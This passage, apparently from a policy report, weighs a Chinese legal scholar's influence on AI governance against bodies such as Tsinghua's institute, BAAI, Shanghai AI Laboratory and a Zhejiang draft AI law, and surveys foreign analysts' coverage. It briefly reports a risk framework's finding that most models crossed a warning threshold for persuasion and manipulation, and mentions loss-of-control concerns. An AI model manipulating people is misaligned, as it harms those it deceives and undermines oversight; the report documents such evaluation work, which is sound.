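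In 2021 that committee published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. The norms are an official text from a body with a named chairman, and no comparable document exists for Ji's pilot-zone committee. But the chairman may not have written the norms himself, and they bind companies far less than a statute would.

Xue is also active in frontier AI safety, which deals with severe risks from the most capable models, such as misuse and loss of human control. He signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems.

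Xue's work has one real link to SJTU. He led the drafting of a 2024 report by several Chinese institutions that treats AI safety as a global public good. Singer and colleagues cite a copy on the website of SJTU's School of International and Public Affairs, which is separate from Ji's institute. Ji is connected to Xue more loosely, through the national committee, which supported Ji's AI Center.

In February 2025 Xue's circle gained a formal platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted alongside the Paris AI summit as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT and the two laboratories discussed below, and its listed address is at Tsinghua. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government.

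At its launch, the association had no visible staff or budget of its own and did not test models itself. Singer and colleagues suggest that its members may be influencing China's leaders, citing official warnings about AI risk in April 2025. This is also an inference from similar language. The association's existence is firmer evidence of influence, because its founders spent months arguing for such a body and then got one with government support.

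Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build the network: Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of them works at SJTU. There is no known evidence that Ji or his institute is part of the network, though other SJTU researchers could have smaller roles in it.

### The laboratories

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory have engineers who can test models for officials, which no law school can offer. Both belong to CnAISDA. According to Singer and colleagues, tests by its members range from checking for output the government considers damaging to China's image to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

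BAAI has a channel to government because it is a state-backed research centre. Its 2024 conference hosted an early public discussion of a Chinese AI safety institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. It has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The United States has since put BAAI on its trade blacklist, which makes similar work with Americans harder.

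Shanghai AI Laboratory is more directly involved in making standards. In 2023 the national AI standardisation group chose it to lead work on large models together with companies such as Baidu and Huawei. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how developers should identify severe risks, measure them and decide when to stop. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that no developer should accept.

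The lab then applied the framework to models of the time and found that none had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Much stronger models have appeared since. The framework is voluntary, and no known Chinese regulation adopts its thresholds. It therefore has no documented influence on a rule, though a regulator could adopt its thresholds.

Someone also has to turn goal alignment, the central idea of Ji's 2026 keynote, into tests, and the lab's framework is one attempt to do that for severe risks. Ji could help answer the question of who can challenge a test result and who hears the challenge, which the engineers cannot settle by measurement.

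### Fudan and Ji's standing in Shanghai

The most awkward comparison for Ji is with the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, also in Shanghai. The Shanghai government supports the center, whose subject overlaps heavily with that of Ji's own AI Center. If the city regarded Ji as its main adviser on global AI governance, SJTU would have been an obvious home for such a center. But the city may have had other reasons to support one at Fudan, such as a wish to spread money among universities, and it can consult both Ji and Fudan.

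The Fudan center produced a report on the risks and ethics of superintelligence, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), for the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its nine listed expert advisers include one from the state electronics standards institute. The adviser from SJTU is Yan Hongxiu, a philosopher of technology. Ji is not among them, although he had already written about superintelligence.

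Ji and Yao have both appeared at the conference, where Yao warned about extinction. This is weak evidence of cooperation, though Ji may also have co-written work or organised events with members of these centres.

| Body | Main output | Official channel | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji's institute | Legal theory, a journal, conferences | Ji's advisory posts | No effect on a rule known |
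| I-AIIG (Tsinghua) | Policy advice, international talks | Xue's chairmanship of the national committee | Ethical norms of 2021, through the committee |
| CASS Law Institute | Model AI Law, legal commentary | Part of a state academy | A complete draft law, not adopted |
| BAAI | Technical research, safety tests | State-backed research centre | Red-teaming with Singapore |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical research, safety tests | National standards work | A voluntary risk framework |
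| Fudan center | Reports on AI governance | City government support | No effect on a rule known |

### A fairer comparison

This comparison is partly unfair to the socio-legal institute, which did not set out to test whether a model can help build a chemical weapon or to draft statutes. The table also leaves out private advice, and that omission favours bodies that publish drafts and frameworks.

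Zhejiang University is a better comparison because Sun Xiaoxia, the scholar behind its expert draft of an AI law, is also a legal theorist. His Digital Rule of Law Institute and three other bodies released the draft on 24 September 2026. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reported that the team spent nearly six months on the draft and cut it from 174 articles to 99. The team also visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with ministries.

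Sun argues that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgment is and what task people give it. The draft therefore grades all three. It sets four levels of capability, from assisting a person to acting autonomously, and four levels of "cognitive maturity", which includes accuracy, error correction and whether a human can take over. It also sets three levels of task impact and presumes that judicial decisions belong at the highest.

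If a system can carry out a long series of actions but cannot reliably notice when something has gone wrong, Sun would allow it to do low-impact work but not tasks on which someone's safety depends. This turns a theory of AI into a licensing rule, and the rule covers the autonomous systems that worry Ji. Sun admits that his team has yet to settle how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch or how the assessments would fit with existing liability law.

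Scholars who spoke to Caixin for *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) thought the draft also responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many approvals. Teams learn this sort of detail by visiting companies, and it makes a draft more useful to officials who want to promote the industry.

Sun's draft has no more legal force than the earlier two. But a legal theorist at a university produced it in half a year, so the fact that the institute is academic cannot fully explain why Ji has no comparable text. While working on the draft, the Zhejiang team also did research for two draft Hangzhou regulations, one of them on the AI industry. Once the city publishes those regulations, anyone can compare their wording with the team's proposals.

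## What foreign analysts have made of his work

Two natural places to check whether Ji is seen abroad as shaping Chinese AI policy are DigiChina, a US-based project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation that reports in English on AI safety in China. Both follow Chinese scholars as well as officials.

Neither DigiChina nor Concordia AI is known to have discussed Ji or the institute. He does not appear in DigiChina's August 2023 forum on the Model AI Law, in Concordia AI's spring 2024 report on AI safety in China, or in three issues of its newsletter, AI Safety in China, from late 2025 and spring 2026. No headline names him in DigiChina's newsletter from January 2023 to May 2025 or in Concordia AI's from May to October 2026, though headlines rarely name law professors. Both organisations have published much more, so a mention elsewhere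 is quite possible. The most likely place is the edition of Concordia AI's report that came out on 14 July 2026, a month after Ji called for a law on agents in a *Caixin* essay.

### Whom DigiChina and Concordia AI treat as influential

In his introduction to the DigiChina forum, Graham Webster presented Zhou Hui's team at CASS as influential policy thinkers. He cited the draft itself and Zhou's positions, including chair of a research project on AI ethics and regulation. The five specialists who commented on the draft name only two other Chinese scholars: Wang Jun, who helped write it, and Zhou Hanhua, who had worked on China's privacy law.

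Zhou Hanhua's experience shows that drafting a law does not guarantee influence over the final version. A government office asked his team to work on a privacy law, and they produced a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and by the time officials revived it, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft is visible in the 2021 statute. Mingli Shi, another contributor, recalls that Zhou also wanted a new agency for data protection, but several bodies still share that job.

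Concordia AI's selection is easier to reconstruct because its staff explain some of their methods. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) covers only frontier AI, including specialised systems with dangerous abilities. It counts a technical group as important if one member is among the last two or three authors listed on at least three safety papers, since those authors probably guided the research. Two of the eleven groups that qualify are SJTU laboratories. Concordia AI therefore knows Ji's university well, but its method selects engineers and would not identify a law professor such as Ji.

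The report has no such rule for policy experts, but it often explains why a person matters, usually by citing their access to officials. Gao Wen, a computer scientist, briefed Xi Jinping on AI in 2018 and later wrote about the risk of extinction in two Party newspapers. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing AI institute, spoke to delegates of the national advisory assembly. Officials from the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, the Cyberspace Administration and two ministries attended a meeting on the Scholars' Draft. There is no public record of a comparable meeting about Ji's work.

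The editors of the newsletter AI Safety in China judge legal scholars in much the same way. In late 2025 they called Zhou Hui a leading legal scholar when they covered his journal essay on AI legislation. Zhou wanted the State Council to be able to suspend the development of especially dangerous AI, under strict conditions. In spring 2026 they used "leading" again for the CASS scholars and for Zhang Linghan's circle, after both groups wrote about extreme risks. Another issue described Zhang as an influential policy expert and the lead author of a draft law.

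Concordia AI also works with some of the people it covers. It says it advises on Chinese AI policy and has taken consulting fees from companies, but denies that this affected the 2024 report. In early 2026 it co-hosted a workshop with Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, and Xue spoke at its Shanghai forum that summer. These ties don't make its coverage wrong, since Xue would be hard to leave out of any account of Chinese AI governance, but a scholar outside that circle, as Ji seems to be, is easier to miss.

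### Carnegie and MIRI

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Washington think tank that published the study by Singer and colleagues, treats Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan as "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until a government adopts it. They qualify because they have government links and the AI safety association they argued for was set up. This test is harder to meet than holding a post, and Ji has no known success of this kind.

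It is also a fairly narrow test. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the government probably backed the new association mainly to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home was economic growth through AI. The three may therefore have more influence on how China presents itself abroad than on the rules that Chinese companies and courts must follow. A study of this association would also miss anyone who shaped a court's internal procedures.

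The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo that collects statements showing China's willingness to coordinate with other countries. Most come from the state, including Xi's call in July 2026 for measures against loss of control. The four experts it quotes are Xue, Yao, Zeng Yi and Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua specialist in international security. MIRI chose them for their prominence and for what they had said about catastrophic risk or cooperation, and did not try to measure their effect on Chinese law. Ji's proposal for shared international standards would fit the memo, but Zeng's warning of extinction at the UN Security Council supports its argument more strongly.

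These organisations draw on one another, so Ji's absence from all their material is weaker evidence that he lacks influence than it looks. MIRI relied on Singer and colleagues for its account of the Chinese association's leadership, on Concordia AI for an interview with Zeng, and on DigiChina for the translation of a government plan. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI contributed to DigiChina's forum and co-wrote the 2024 report. If one organisation had overlooked an influential scholar, the others could easily have done the same.

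### English-language research on Chinese courts

Researchers who study China's smart courts have more reason to read Ji, and at least one cites him. Papagianneas's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Smart courts, smart justice?* (2024), lists Ji's 2018 Chinese article on judicial power in the age of AI. The entry alone does not show why the thesis cites it. Papagianneas might have taken up Ji's worry about who is responsible for a machine-drafted judgment, or simply counted him among the early writers on the subject. Liu Yanhong and Ma Changshan also have one entry each, so Ji's single entry does not set him apart from his Chinese colleagues.

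Ji may have mattered more to this field as an editor than as an author. The thesis lists at least five articles from the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, which he founded. One is Papagianneas's own article on smart courts and the supervision of judges, and another is Kwai Hang Ng and Peter Chan's study of China's attempt to measure judges' work in numbers. The journal gave foreign and Chinese researchers a place to publish on problems that concern Ji. Still, the arguments are the contributors' own, and some contributors would surely have published elsewhere.

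Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, address almost the same question as Ji but describe the technology in much more detail. In Zhejiang, a virtual assistant called Xiao Zhi summarises the points in dispute during a hearing, calculates awards and drafts documents. A court using it could hear and decide a loan case in under half an hour. Other courts use software that compares a judgment with similar past cases and alerts supervisors when it falls outside the usual range. These examples illustrate Ji's picture of the court as an assembly line, though many of them come from courts and state media with an interest in praising the technology. Chen and Li cite another Chinese scholar, Zuo Weimin, rather than Ji on the tools that transcribe hearings and find similar cases.

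Ji concentrates on how the technology affects judges and legal argument, whereas Chen and Li ask which problems it solves for the state. They argue that it helps overloaded courts decide more cases and that predicted outcomes encourage parties to settle without a judge pressing them. They also argue that free online advice helps citizens use the law without relying on activist lawyers, who might turn a case into a political cause. Chen and Li surveyed about a thousand internet users and interviewed more than a hundred people seeking legal aid, and they conclude from the results that the technology could strengthen a Chinese form of authoritarian legality.

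But they worry about what happens when lawyers lose their role. They distinguish between law as rules that discipline people and law that can change in response to reasons, and they think the second kind needs lawyers. This is close to Ji's defence of legal argumentation, but as with Lei Lei, the resemblance does not show that they got the idea from him.

Chen and Li also note that the central government promotes smart courts but usually leaves the design of the tools to local authorities and private companies. A scholar such as Ji could therefore influence the programme by advising a single court or software supplier. That advice need not appear in any national document, and foreign analysts who follow national legislation would probably never hear of it.

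### Why the coverage is thin

Ji has some recognition abroad, as his post at United Nations University shows. But the organisation's description of him on its blog is not an independent assessment, because he is its co-chair.

A UN role drew Concordia AI's attention to Song Haitao, a colleague of Ji's who heads SJTU's AI research institute. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved Song as one of 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, profiled him and noted his important role in national standards, especially for AI in robots and other physical machines. The panel must produce an annual report on the risks and benefits of AI, so Song has a part in a formal UN document. No one in Ji's network is known to have an equivalent role.

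Language is the weakest explanation for the thin coverage of Ji. Concordia AI's staff regularly summarise articles from Chinese journals, DigiChina exists partly to translate Chinese texts, and Papagianneas cited Ji's Chinese-language work. Ji has also published in English on judicial power. Translating his *Caixin* essay on agents would test this explanation. If analysts then began to discuss the essay, that would suggest language was a bigger barrier than it seems.

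His theoretical style probably explains more. An academic article can get into the newsletter AI Safety in China, but it helps if the author proposes something officials could do. The newsletter covered in some detail a paper in which Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University's law school proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models. Its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) gave similar attention to a 13-page draft law by Nanjing University scholars led by Chen Kun. A policy analyst would find much less to report in Ji's 2019 article, which catalogues legal topics and describes a method for weighting them. This explanation does not fit his *Caixin* essay, in which he calls for a law.

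Concordia AI, Carnegie and MIRI probably paid Ji little attention because they focus on frontier AI safety. For most of the time he has written about AI, Ji has focused on judges, sentencing software and court procedure, which fall outside that field. The 2024 report and the Carnegie study both appeared before his 2026 essays on accelerationism and agents. This explanation fits DigiChina less well, because it covers a wider range of digital policy. But its forums have centred on draft laws and official announcements. For the July 2026 World AI Conference, it asked specialists about Xi's speech, two government initiatives and a new model, which gave them no obvious reason to discuss a sociologist of law.

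Foreign analysts may also have written little about Ji because he has had little influence. Their thin coverage fits this explanation but adds little evidence beyond the Chinese record, because they mostly rely on the same published drafts, speeches and official notices.

Concordia AI's newsletters since June 2026 could help show which explanation for Ji's absence is right. Agents are now among Concordia's main subjects, and AI Safety in China had already described a 90-page report on them by a national standards body. If later issues discussed comparable essays by other Chinese lawyers but not Ji's, a focus on frontier safety could no longer explain his absence. The editors might have found his argument too general or thought he lacked influence, and they could say which. Judges, software suppliers and Shanghai officials who could have used his advice would have to be asked whether he did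 lack influence.
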